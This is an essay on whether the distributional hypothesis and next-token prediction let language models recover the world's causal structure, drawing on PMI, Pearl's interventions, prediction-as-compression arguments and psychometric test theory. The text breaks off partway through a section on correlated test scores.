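# Does the distributional hypothesis hold for natural language? Text statistics and the causal structure of the world

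## What the distributional hypothesis says, and three claims made in its name

The distributional hypothesis is that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. Linguists first stated it in the 1950s, and most methods for representing words in computers are based on it. These include the large language models used in today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. People often invoke the hypothesis for the much larger claim that the statistics of text reflect how the world works, so a system that predicts text well must have learned what causes what.

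Barometers illustrate the difference between the two ideas. A barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. People write about this, so the words "barometer" and "storm" occur together in text far more often than they would by chance. Someone who knew only how often they occur together could tell that barometers and storms are related, but not that pushing the needle down with a finger wouldn't change the weather. It is harder to say whether the rest of what people write supplies that information.

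### Harris and Firth

Zellig Harris, an American linguist, gave the thesis its working form in a 1954 paper, "Distributional Structure". As Brunila and LaViolette (2022) recount in *What company do words keep?*, one of his examples is that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" share nearly all their surroundings in text, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some, and Harris thought the degree of overlap was enough to work out how the meanings relate. His general statement, which Sahlgren (2008) quotes from a reprint in *The distributional hypothesis*, is that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". This statement compares words with other words and doesn't explain what an oculist is. Harris conceded that nobody could fully define a word's meaning from the words that occur with it.

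The slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. His example was "ass", as in "you silly ass" and "don't be such an ass". Firth called this habitual company collocation. He also pointed out that people write "cows give milk" but don't write the same about lionesses or tigresses, so collocation already distinguishes these words. But he treated collocation as one level of meaning among several. Another was the "context of situation", which includes who is present, what they are doing, which objects matter, and what effect the words have. A corpus, meaning a collected body of text, preserves very little of this context.

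Neither Harris nor Sahlgren thought that text matches the world item by item. In a passage that Brunila and LaViolette quote, Harris denied that language conforms one-to-one to "some independently discoverable structure of meaning". Sahlgren accepts that, as a consequence, distributional models capture the meanings in the text, not those in people's heads or in the world.

### From counting words to predicting them

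To use the hypothesis on a computer, researchers first count. For each word they tally which other words occur nearby, say within four words on either side. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that defines an arrow in a space with one dimension for each context word. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For counts, the cosine runs from 0, when two words share no contexts, to 1, when their contexts occur in the same proportions. "Digital" and "information" score 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" score 0.018. Real tables have tens of thousands of columns.

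Two words can be close because they occur together, as "barometer" and "storm" do, or because they share neighbours, as "barometer" and "thermometer" do. The distributional hypothesis concerns shared neighbours. Sahlgren shows that the two relations pick out very different words for "knife" in a ten-million-word corpus of school texts. Words that shared its neighbours included "spoon", "shovel" and "hammer". Words that occurred with it included "cut" and "blade", and also "Noni" and "Nimuk", a boy and his dog in a story with a knife in it.

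Raw counts favour common words, which occur near everything. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed a correction that researchers now call pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

In 15 million words of newswire from 1987, "doctors" occurred 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times, and "nurses" followed "doctors" within a five-word window 30 times. The ratio is 30 × 15,000,000 / (1,105 × 241), or about 1,690, and the score is its base-2 logarithm, 10.7. That is slightly too high, because the window leaves four places where "nurses" could occur. Dividing by four gives a ratio of about 420 and a score of 8.7. A score of zero means the words occur independently, and a negative score means they occur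 together less often than chance would predict. Negative scores are unreliable in small corpora, and many researchers set them to zero, a variant that the textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* calls positive PMI.

By definition, PMI stays the same when x and y are swapped, so it cannot contain a causal direction. Church and Hanks did keep track of word order, and found that in 44 million words of newswire from 1988, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. Such asymmetries don't show causal direction either, and Church and Hanks attributed them to factors ranging from sexism to syntax.

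Later methods learn word vectors through prediction instead of counting. The word2vec software, released in 2013, starts with random vectors and trains a classifier to predict whether a given word, such as "jam", is likely to occur near "apricot". Training moves the two vectors closer together for each pair found in the text, and moves them apart for each pair made with a randomly drawn word. The researcher then keeps the vectors and discards the classifier's predictions. This method is closer to counting than it looks, because word2vec implicitly fits a table of counts with positive-PMI weights, as Jurafsky and Martin explain.

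A language model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In base 2, the loss is measured in bits: a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three, and 1/1,000 gives about ten. PMI is measured in the same unit. In the 1987 newswire, the negative log probability of "nurses" is 15.9 bits at a random place and 7.2 bits at one of the four places after "doctors". The PMI is the difference, 8.7 bits.

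Averaged over a whole body of text, the loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

p stands for the true probabilities of each continuation in the text and q for the model's. H(p), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they agree. Training therefore pushes a model toward the distribution of text, and the equation has no term for the storms that the text describes.

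### Observing and intervening

A causal structure is an account of which variables affect which others, and so of what would change if someone set one of them from outside. Researchers draw it as a graph of arrows. The barometer needs two:

barometer reading ← air pressure → storm

Suppose that pressure is low on 200 days out of 1,000. On those days the barometer reads low 95% of the time and a storm comes 60% of the time, independently of the reading. On the other 800 days, a low reading and a storm each happen 5% of the time, again independently. The barometer then reads low on 230 days, and storms come on 116 of them, so someone who observes a low reading should put the chance of a storm at about 50%. Now suppose that someone forces the needle down on days picked at random. This intervention cuts the arrow from pressure to reading, so storms come on those days at their ordinary rate of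 160 days in 1,000, or 16%. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | low) is 0.50 and P(storm | do(low)) is 0.16.

A rival graph has a single arrow, from barometer to storm. Suppose the barometer reads low on 23% of days, with no cause in the graph, and storms follow about 50% of low readings and 6% of the rest. With the unrounded figures, this graph produces the same table of days as the first, so counting readings and storms can't distinguish the two graphs, however many days are counted. Yet they predict different effects on storms when someone moves the needle with a finger. Measuring the pressure helps, because in the two-arrow graph the reading adds no information about storms once the pressure is known. But this is also true of a third graph, in which the barometer reading causes the pressure and the pressure causes the storm.

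Text differs from a table of days because people write down causes as well as events. They write that low pressure brings storms, that tapping the glass did no good, or that an experiment came out differently when the experimenter changed something. Any case for learning causes from text has to rely on sentences like these or on assumptions that rule out the rival graphs.

### Similarity, mirroring, recoverability

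The similarity claim is the modest reading of the distributional hypothesis: similarity of context goes with similarity of meaning. This is Harris's version, and most later definitions keep to it. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) places it under a more general hypothesis, that patterns of word use can help work out what people mean, which is still a claim about people and their meanings. Whether context and meaning are merely correlated or one produces the other is a separate question. *The power of context* (2026), on near-synonyms in Hindi, sets that question aside, though its author believes that words occur where they do because of what they mean.

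Researchers can test the similarity claim against human judgements. In the SimLex-999 dataset, people rated the similarity of word pairs from 0 to 10, with "vanish" and "disappear" at 9.8 and "hole" and "agreement" at 0.3. The claim would be false if distances between word vectors were unrelated to these ratings, but the distances do track them. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) counts the success of language models as a partial vindication of the approach.

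Antonyms are the known difficulty for the similarity claim. News can be good or bad and soup hot or cold, so opposites share most of their contexts, and simple distributional models cannot tell them from synonyms. Sahlgren replies that similarity is a broad notion that includes both relations, and that people rate it quickly and largely agree with one another. This is a fair defence of the claim, but similarity in this broad sense does not separate words with the same meaning from words with opposite meanings. "The barometer rose" and "the barometer fell" differ only in their verbs, which appear in much the same contexts, yet they lead to different forecasts.

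Some authors already speak of "strong" and "weak" versions of the hypothesis. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) describes the strong version as the claim that distribution can fully characterise meaning. One can hold this claim, as Sahlgren more or less does, without any view on whether text matches the world.

The mirroring claim holds that frequencies and dependencies among words match those among the things the words are about. Evidence against it comes from counting the words and the things and comparing the two. In the 1988 newswire, "water" was the object of "drink" 43 times and "beer" 29 times, but this is weak evidence that Americans drank three waters for every two beers. Researchers call this kind of gap between text and world reporting bias. Firth's example of cows and milk is another case, since lionesses also give milk and the collocation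 reflects the dairy trade rather than the biology of mammals.

The recoverability claim asks for less. It holds that the world's structure can be inferred from enough text, even where the two distributions differ. A reader who learns that lions are mammals and that mammals suckle their young can work out that lionesses give milk, without ever seeing the words together. Jurafsky and Martin have a smaller example, the word "ongchoi", which a reader meets sautéed with garlic, over rice and among salty sauces. Since spinach and chard turn up in the same places, the reader guesses a leafy green and is right. (The plant is a relative of morning glory, which the recipes do not reveal.)

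Recent papers tend to move from the claim about similarity to the claim about recoverability without saying so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces the hypothesis as the idea that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests a stronger idea, which it identifies as the intuition behind several well-known results, that a large network trained on enough text comes to model what the text is about.

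Refuting recoverability takes two worlds that differ in structure but produce the same text; a mismatch between word counts and the world is not enough. Suppose a local newspaper reports all 160 storms in the 1,000 days above but only one calm day in forty, which makes 21 reports of calm. Storms then fill 88% of its weather reports but only 16% of the actual days, so mirroring fails badly. A reader who knows the editor's habit can still multiply 21 by 40 and recover the 840 calm days. Without that knowledge, the reader can't distinguish this town from a much stormier one that had 160 storms and 21 calm days in 181 days, and whose editor reported them all. If the paper also gave the number of storms in the last thousand days, the reader could work out which town it was. How much of the recoverability claim survives depends on how often text contains such lines, and on what can be proved when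 it does not.

Mirroring does not guarantee recoverability either, at least for causes. If a newspaper accurately printed the barometer reading and the weather every day, its text would match the world's frequencies exactly. The text would still fit both a causal graph in which air pressure causes storms and one in which the barometer does.

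## The argument that predicting text requires a model of the world

The best-known argument for the recoverability claim starts from the task that language models learn. Its proponents usually give it in a sentence or two, but it needs three premises:

1. Processes in the world produce text.
2. The best predictor of text must model those processes.
3. Training pushes language models toward the best predictor.

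If all three hold, a model that predicts text well enough has learned how the world works from text alone. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, summarized the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The argument does not depend on the mirroring claim, because a good predictor could correct for lopsided reporting, as a reader who knows a newspaper editor's habits can.

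### What produces text

The first premise is easy to accept for some kinds of text. Weather stations keep logs, laboratories publish tables of measurements, and newspapers print election results. The next words in such a text depend on what happened, which the writer often could not have guessed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) makes this point about news stories and the results sections of scientific papers in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Perhaps no human could predict the next event in a news story, but a language model's loss depends on how well it predicts the sentence that reports that event.

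Most text, though, is written by people. Sutskever's explanation to Patel begins with the reality that produced the token, but a few sentences later he turns to people and says a model could also deduce their thoughts, feelings and ideas. Yudkowsky likewise describes the task as modelling what the writer was thinking.

Predicting text well requires a model of writers as well as a model of the world. Some pupils write "54" after "7 × 8 =", and the best predictor gives that mistake the probability with which pupils make it. After "the Earth is", it should give different probabilities to the next word on a flat-Earth forum than in a geology textbook. A model that put all its probability on true statements would have a higher loss than one that also took account of who was writing. But predicting a meteorologist's next sentence well also requires some knowledge of meteorology. Because the distribution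 of text depends on facts about both the world and writers, a low average loss doesn't show how much of each a model has learned. Instrument readings depend less on the writer, but they are open to the objection from measurement theory that scores are not distributed like what causes them.

### What the best predictor must contain

Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with text that is harder to predict than to write. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Someone writing the line "8,633, 89, 97" only has to multiply, but a model predicting "89" after "8,633" has to find the factors, which is much harder for large numbers. Another example is a list of hashes, which are codes that a computer can easily make from a piece of text but cannot feasibly turn back into it. If a page gives the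 hash before the text, a model has to recover the text from the hash to predict it. So the best predictor may need abilities that the writer lacked.

The primes also show that the best predictor does not have to retrace the process that produced the text. The writer multiplied the primes to get the product, and the predictor has to recover the primes from the product. Prediction requires the relation between the two, and it can go from effect to cause as well as from cause to effect.

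Sutskever gave a more formal argument in August 2023, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley that *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* transcribes. It rests on the equivalence of prediction and compression. A program that uses a model's predictions can store a file in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Now take two files, X and Y, say a collection of English newspapers and a collection of French ones. A good compressor should need no more room for both together than for the two separately:

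|C(X, Y)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

Any saving comes from structure that the files share, and a better compressor finds more of it. The limit is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, called the data's Kolmogorov complexity, K(X). For any compressor C, K(X) is at most |C(X)| + |C|, up to a constant, where |C(X)| is the length of the compressed file and |C| is the length of the compressor's code. This is because the compressed file and the code that unpacks it together form a program that outputs the data. No algorithm can compute K(X) in general. Sutskever suggests that a neural network is a small computer, that training searches over the programs it can run, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.

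This is a good argument that an ideal predictor would exploit every regularity that helps compress text, but it doesn't follow that those regularities are causes. Sutskever acknowledged that a dataset may contain nothing useful for the task one cares about. He also conceded that one can explain the behaviour of GPT models, OpenAI's family of language models, without his theory, by supposing that they learn the conditional distribution of text on the internet.

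The barometer example shows the gap. Suppose the only text is a daily bulletin giving the reading and then the weather, with the frequencies used earlier. The lowest possible loss is about 1.25 bits a day, 0.78 for the reading and 0.47 for the weather. A predictor can achieve this using either the true graph or the false one, in which the barometer causes the storms, because both give the same frequencies. Compression even favours the false graph, which needs only three numbers: how often the reading is low, and the chance of a storm after a low reading and after a high one. The true graph needs five, because it has to describe the unseen pressure and its effect on both the reading and the weather.

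*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) defines the requirement precisely. A summary T of the text so far is "predictive sufficient" if it determines π, the probabilities of the next token given all of that text, so that π = h(T) for some function h. A model that keeps only such a summary can reach the lowest possible loss. Anything about the earlier text that does not change the next token's probabilities is irrelevant to the loss.

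The second premise therefore needs rewording. The best predictor must track every difference in the world that affects the text, and it can ignore all the others. The lowest loss doesn't require a perfect simulation of the Earth, although such a simulation would predict the Earth's text. People sometimes call language models simulators, which can suggest that a miniature Earth is running inside the network. How much the best predictor can ignore depends on what people write down. If they write only bulletins, it can ignore the difference between a needle that fell and a needle that someone pushed, but it can't ignore that difference once people also write about tapping the glass.

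### How close training comes

The third premise concerns actual models, and none of them is the best predictor. Suppose that knowing some fact saves one bit on one token in ten million. The average loss then falls by one ten-millionth of a bit:

1 bit × 1/10,000,000 = 0.0000001 bits per token

A model could lack ten thousand facts of this kind and still be nearly perfect by the usual measure, with an average loss within a thousandth of a bit of the optimum.

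Lacking causal knowledge can add just as little to a model's average loss. A model might treat a barometer needle that someone has pushed down like one that fell by itself. When a story reports the weather after such a push, the model gives a storm a 50% chance, but the true figure is 16%. If the stories follow the true frequencies, this mistake adds an average of 0.37 bits to the loss at the word that reports the weather. With one such word in ten million tokens, the average loss per token rises by less than 0.00000004 bits, and the model's forecasts from ordinary bulletins remain as good as any other model's.

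Sutskever's compression argument suggests a reply. If a fact saves one bit each time it matters, and it matters once in ten million tokens, it will save a million bits over ten trillion tokens. An ideal compressor would include the fact if it took a thousand bits to state, but would leave out one that appeared only once in the corpus and saved a single bit. General principles save even more, since one principle can help predict many different sentences. But training adjusts the network a little after each batch of text, without weighing a fact's total saving against the bits needed to state it. With batches of a million tokens, the fact in this example would come up in about one batch in ten. The network also has limited room, which the fact must share with everything else that would lower the loss.

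Yudkowsky claims that the training task is harder than being a human. Some readers of his essay objected that the minimum of a loss function is little guide to the loss a particular system can reach, which depends on its architecture and its limits. Others replied that he meant only that training still rewards improvement beyond human ability. This weaker claim is sound, but it doesn't establish how far a model will improve. Yudkowsky himself mentions one limit, which is that a model like GPT-4 has a fixed number of serial steps to predict each token of a text that someone may have spent days on.

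Today's best systems are not a clean test of the argument either. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) asks what any system could infer from text alone about the meanings speakers intend. It notes that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, so their successes may be partly due to images or later training. Sutskever has also grown more cautious about what training achieves. In a second interview on Patel's podcast, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

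The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* supports the argument with an analogy from neuroscience. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain builds a model of the world by constantly predicting sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If predicting sense data can produce a world model, predicting tokens might too. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that prediction is too simple a task to produce understanding. But animals also act on the world. An infant who pushes a cup off a table sees what follows from the push, whereas a model learning from a fixed body of text cannot affect the text that comes next, so it can learn about interventions only from people's descriptions of them.

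### Pietsch's account of difference-making

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that variety in text can largely take the place of experiments. He starts from the puzzle that language models seem to have learned causal structure without using the methods described by the two main theories of causal inference. They don't calculate with Pearl's "do" notation or follow the potential-outcomes approach, which compares what happened to someone who was treated with what would have happened without the treatment. Pietsch thinks they use an older kind of reasoning, which he calls variational induction and traces back through John Stuart Mill to medieval philosophers.

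Its main tool is the method of difference. For example, someone in an unfamiliar room who wants to know which switch works the ceiling light can flip one switch and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch is relevant; otherwise it is irrelevant, at least while the others stay as they are. The variety of the cases matters because flipping the same switch a hundred times would not show whether the one beside it works the light.

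In a language model, the words so far take the place of the switches and the next word takes the place of the light. Pietsch's example is a set of four training sentences that begin like "the English word 'dog' translates to the German", with the last word hidden:

| Change from the first sentence | Hidden word |
|---|---|
| none | Hund |
| "word" becomes "token" | Hund |
| "German" becomes "French" | chien |
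| "dog" becomes "cat" | Katze |

The second sentence shows that swapping "word" for "token" makes no difference. The third and fourth show that "German" and "dog" both matter. A network can represent the combination with a simple function. Let x₁ be 1 if "dog" is present and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ do the same for "German". Then max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 only when both words are present, and later layers can use that value to raise the probability of "Hund".

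Pietsch's central claim is that training a model to lower its loss on varied enough text has the same result as making these comparisons one pair at a time. A model that ignored "German" would get at least one of the four sentences wrong, as would a model that treated "token" as important. Each mistake raises the loss, so as training reduces the loss, the network gradually learns which words matter. Since models predict probabilities, a word matters if changing it changes the probabilities of what comes next.

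A network needs varied sentences to learn which words determine the ending. Suppose the only two sentences are "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'" and "the English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'". Three earlier words differ, and any of them could be responsible for the new ending. Pietsch says that limits on a network's size favour a simple solution, such as treating the three words as a single expression, but simplicity isn't enough to determine which word mattered without more sentences.

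As support, he notes that OpenAI wanted text from as many domains as possible for GPT-2, and that developers routinely delete repeated sentences, which improves the resulting models. This is decent evidence that variety matters more than repetition, but weaker evidence for the method of difference in particular, since nearly any statistical method that has to generalize will do better with varied data.

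The method also requires what Pietsch calls homogeneity, which means that the cases compared must agree in everything relevant except what is under study. A test of whether a switch controls a light, for example, is worthless if someone else is flipping switches in the next room. For text, the words so far must determine at least the probabilities of the next one, and everything else must be either irrelevant or already reflected in those words. Pietsch grants that this can fail, and that a speaker's psychology or surroundings may matter without showing up in the text, but he thinks the success of language models justifies the assumption after the fact.

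His comparison with experiments is weakest here. In a randomized trial, chance determines who gets the medicine, so any other differences between the two groups are accidental. Developers also shuffle their training documents, but this only changes the order in which the model processes them. It doesn't separate what a writer mentions from the writer's reasons for mentioning it.

### From words to things

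Translation is a convenient example because the facts to be learned are about words. A system that has learned which words make a difference to "Hund", the German word for a dog, has learned most of what there is to know about translating it. Weather is different because the facts to be learned are not about words. Consider the sentence "The barometer fell all morning, and the evening was stormy." If "fell" becomes "rose", the likely last word becomes "fine", and a good predictor must respond to that change. But the altered sentence describes a different day, with different air pressure, rather than the same day with the needle moved by hand.

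So changing a word can change what comes next in a text even when the thing it describes has no such effect in the world. Text can also predict a cause from its effect. The natural next word after "The street was wet, so it must have" is "rained", and changing "wet" to "dry" changes the ending, but drying the street would not stop the rain. By Pietsch's own standard, causal relationships are those that allow someone to manipulate the outcome, so the wet street is not a cause of the rain.

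Pietsch gives an example that seems to answer the objection, but its reasoning holds only when the text mentions the cause. Rain makes streets wet, and people in raincoats appear alongside wet streets 95% of the time. Pietsch argues that a system predicting wet streets from both should learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them even slightly would produce errors that relying on rain alone avoids. When a writer mentions the raincoats but not the rain, the raincoats are the best evidence available, and the best predictor uses them. The same problem arises with the bulletins that never mention air pressure.

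Another difficulty is that variational induction finds connections of meaning as well as causal ones. Changing "bachelor" to "husband" changes whether "unmarried" comes next because of how the words are defined, while changing "struck" to "soaked" changes whether a match "lit" because of chemistry. Pietsch counts finding both as a virtue, because people can often treat the same sentence as a definition or as a report without changing a word. It probably is a virtue for predicting text, but recovering causes requires something else to separate the definitional connections from the causal ones.

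Pietsch writes that the causal structure a model finds in text represents relationships in the world, provided that the training corpora are "adequately chosen". Elsewhere he asks that the text cover most of the relevant combinations of circumstances, and says that we can judge whether there was enough text only in hindsight, by whether the model answers correctly. But a model can answer most questions about weather correctly even if it wrongly represents barometers as a cause of storms. Questions about whether moving a barometer's needle by hand changes the weather would expose the error, but few people ask them.

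A corpus adequate for learning causes would have to include reports of what followed when someone changed one thing. For example, a neighbour hosed the street and it got wet under a clear sky, or a child leaned on the glass of a barometer and the needle dropped, but the afternoon stayed fine. Laboratory notebooks and repair manuals are full of such reports, while weather bulletins have none. Because Pietsch's account identifies which sentences provide causal information, it is more useful than a general appeal to prediction. But it assumes that the corpus already contains the right contrasts, which is doubtful for any particular cause.

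### The same success without a world

Other writers conclude from the same fluent models that language never needed the world. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz (2026) argues that language works by generating more language rather than by describing reality. He imagines archaeologists who dig up clay tablets in an unknown script. Someone produces an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. This would be an extraordinary discovery, but nobody would know what the symbols meant. Barenholtz thinks the internet is like these tablets. A language model has no experience of redness and learns to talk only from relations among words, such as those between "red" and "blood", "firetruck" and "stop".

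The tablets do not support such a strong conclusion. Suppose they record eclipses. An algorithm that correctly continued the list would have to contain the period at which eclipses recur, whether or not anyone knew that the symbols were about the Moon. The text would be predictable because eclipses are regular. The algorithm would still lack reference, the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Barenholtz makes a good case only about reference, and a system can capture the structure of the world without it.

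In a reply to his essay, Phillip Hart observed that people created the patterns in language while learning words for the people and things around them, so a machine's ability to continue the patterns doesn't show that they arose without reference. In another reply, John Bishop drew on the linguist Roy Harris (no relation to Zellig Harris, of the distributional hypothesis) to argue that the models have found structure in an archive and not in language itself, which exists only where people are using it. Both replies leave open how much information about the world the archive preserves.

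Rafael Alvarado (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know*, also takes reference to be missing, but he regards this as a defect. For him, the distributional hypothesis is a theory of meaning without reference, and language models are its first real test. The results are mixed, since models write sonnets and pass entrance exams but also state falsehoods fluently. Alvarado holds that these errors follow directly from the hypothesis. In his view, even a model's true statements are only accidentally true, because the system does nothing to establish or check their truth, so they are what philosophers call true beliefs without justification.

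Part of Alvarado's case rests on a doubtful description of how language models work. He says that developers build the distributional hypothesis into the models by feeding them word vectors from an earlier model. In the GPT-2 design that Pietsch describes, the network learns the vectors along with everything else as it is trained to predict text. The models still learn only from text, so Alvarado's worry remains, but the errors are not necessarily built in. Pietsch argues instead that models invent things when they had too little training text on a topic. If he is right, errors should cluster on rarely mentioned facts, whereas errors caused by a lack of reference should persist however much text covers a topic. The arithmetic of rare facts supports the clustering pattern. It doesn't answer Alvarado's point about justification, though a philosopher who thinks that reliable methods are enough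 to justify a belief would reject that point anyway.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod draws nearly the opposite lesson from the models' success. He thinks it partly vindicates the distributional hypothesis, because word vectors work well across a wide range of tasks that involve meaning. A bigram model, which predicts each word from the single word before it, captures only shallow facts about why a word appears. Grindrod argues that a large model's statistics capture the factors that lead people to produce the word, as latent variables inferred from the words they influence.

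A published reply, *LLMs and meaning (again)*, splits this argument into two claims: that word frequencies in the training text reflect meanings, and that a model can closely approximate the probabilities that generated the text. It questions the second claim because people who try out a chatbot explore only a tiny part of what it could be asked, and because the chatbot's strange errors suggest that its measure of which words are close differs from ours. The reply also argues that good output can't establish what the hidden variables represent, and that claiming it can amounts to saying that the outputs have meaning because they look all right to us.

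The reply is right that success alone doesn't identify what is inside a model, and researchers have since built models that predict well without a coherent world model. But its conclusion that the hidden variables represent no meanings at all is too strong. Strange errors show that a model's representation differs from a person's in some respect, but it can still be right about a great deal. Grindrod's evidence is best read as support for the similarity claim, because similar vectors for "purchase" and "buy", or vectors that help with translation, don't show whether the model represents the causes of anything correctly.

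Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, use the term "distributional paradox" for the fact that models built only from patterns of words match human behaviour in surprising ways, yet lack the connection to perception and action that many psychologists consider essential to meaning. In the 1990s, a method that tracked which documents words appeared in scored 64.4% on synonym questions from a test of English as a foreign language, about as well as non-native applicants to English-speaking universities. Later, researchers used the verbs that nouns occur with to predict brain activity for those nouns with 75% accuracy. But someone who had only word vectors and wanted to know what a cat is could look up the nearest word, "cats", then find "felines", and then be led back to "cats".

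They tentatively answer that critics have confused meaning in language, which distributional models do model, with the human system of concepts, which is tied to the senses and the body. Language can convey so much without that system because people have shaped it over many generations to suit the way they think, and its statistics help learners. On this account, the structure in text comes from the world through human minds, so it should be richest where people share experiences and talk about them.

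Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report that older distributional models matched human judgements of similarity much less well when the words were all verbs. They suggest that what it is like to perform an action is less public than what a thing looks like, and so may be reflected less in text. If so, this weakness would be a problem for learning causes from words, because people use verbs such as "push", "tap" and "break" to report interventions.

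## The argument from measurement: why scores are not distributed like what causes them

Psychologists cannot observe ability, anxiety or extraversion directly, so they infer them from answers to tests and questionnaires. For more than a century they have studied how an observed record relates to whatever produced it, a question the argument from prediction leaves open. Their findings count against the mirroring claim. Test scores can depend on an ability and still be distributed quite differently from it, and two scores can rise and fall together even though neither affects the other. If text is a kind of measurement of the world, the same may be true of words.

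### True scores and errors

The oldest model of measurement in psychology, classical test theory, splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The errors average zero and do not correlate with the true scores, so the variances add up:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and errors have a standard deviation of 5. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 11.2, and true scores account for 100/125, or 80%, of their variance. Psychologists call this share the test's reliability. Even in this simple model, observed scores are more spread out than true scores, although anyone who knows the size of the errors can correct for that.

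The term "true score" is misleading, because it means the average score a person would get by taking the same test endlessly and forgetting it each time. The same person has a higher true score on an easy test than on a hard one. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, objects that the true-score model therefore does not adequately represent the attribute the test is supposed to measure. If a pupil took an easy spelling test a thousand times, averaging her scores would remove almost all the random error, but the average would still make her look like a better speller than she is because the test is easy.

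### How a test shapes its scores

Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, included the test itself in his model of scores. *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952) starts from the fact that two tests of the same ability, given to the same people, can produce score distributions with entirely different shapes. Lord concluded that a score is not simply ability plus an independent, normally distributed error. He returned to the subject in *The Relation of Test Score to the Trait Underlying the Test* (1953).

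Lord made the chance of a correct answer an S-shaped function of ability. A common modern version is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Suppose three people with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 each take two ten-item tests, one with all items at difficulty 0 and the other with all items at difficulty −3.

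| Ability | Expected score, difficulty 0 | Expected score, difficulty −3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 9.8 |

The same three people's scores are distributed differently on the two tests. On the first test, equal steps in ability produce equal steps of 2.3 points. On the easy test the steps are 0.7 and 0.3, so someone who saw only those scores would think that the two abler people were nearly equal and that the third lagged behind. Measurement error also differs between the tests, since the ablest person's score varies from one attempt to the next with a standard deviation of 1.4 points on the first test and only 0.4 on the easy one, where it has little room to vary.

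Real scores behave this way. Lord made short tests from 136 male examinees' answers to 28 mathematics questions, nearly all of them algebra. On the nine hardest questions, which between 9% and 34% of the examinees got right, scores bunched near the bottom with a long tail upward. On eleven easy ones, which between 71% and 90% got right, the same examinees' scores bunched near the top with a tail downward. Lord assumed that their ability followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the scores he calculated for each test from this assumption matched the actual scores well. The match is a weaker check on the theory than it looks, because he had estimated the properties of the questions from the same 136 people.

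The shape of a score distribution also depends on how strongly the questions correlate with ability, not just on their difficulty. Lord showed that if every question has a 50% success rate and a correlation of 0.707 with ability, a bell curve of ability produces a flat distribution of scores. With stronger correlations the distribution becomes U-shaped, because most people get either nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. If the questions correlate perfectly with ability, a tester can produce any shape by choosing their difficulties. Lord gives the example of a five-question test on which a quarter of the people score 5 and nobody scores 4.

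None of this makes ability unrecoverable. In the example with three people, anyone who knows the difficulty of a test can turn the expected scores back into abilities:

ability = difficulty + ln(score / (10 − score))

For the lowest score on the easy test, this gives −3 + ln(8.8/1.2), or about −1. The scores are not distributed like what causes them, but the causes can still be recovered from the scores, as with the newspaper whose editor reported every storm but only one calm day in forty.

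Pupils' abilities cannot be recovered from their scores if the test's difficulty is also unknown. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so abilities of −1, 0 and 1 on a test of difficulty −3 produce the same distribution of scores as abilities of 2, 3 and 4 on a test of difficulty 0. Testing more pupils would not distinguish an average class with an easy test from a brilliant class with a moderate one. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, the psychometrician Ben Wright recalls from his schooldays that a mark of 100% might mean that the pupils were smart or that the test was easy.

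It does help if one class takes both tests. If that class averages 5.0 on the first and 9.4 on the second, the difference must come from the tests, since the pupils haven't changed. A tester can then put both tests on one scale and compare classes that each took only one. The scale's zero point is still a convention, as it is in Celsius.

### Correlations from a common cause

Correlations between scores can mislead as badly as their frequencies. Suppose a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test both depend on a general ability F, with all three standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

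X₁ = 0.8F + E₁

X₂ = 0.8F + E₂

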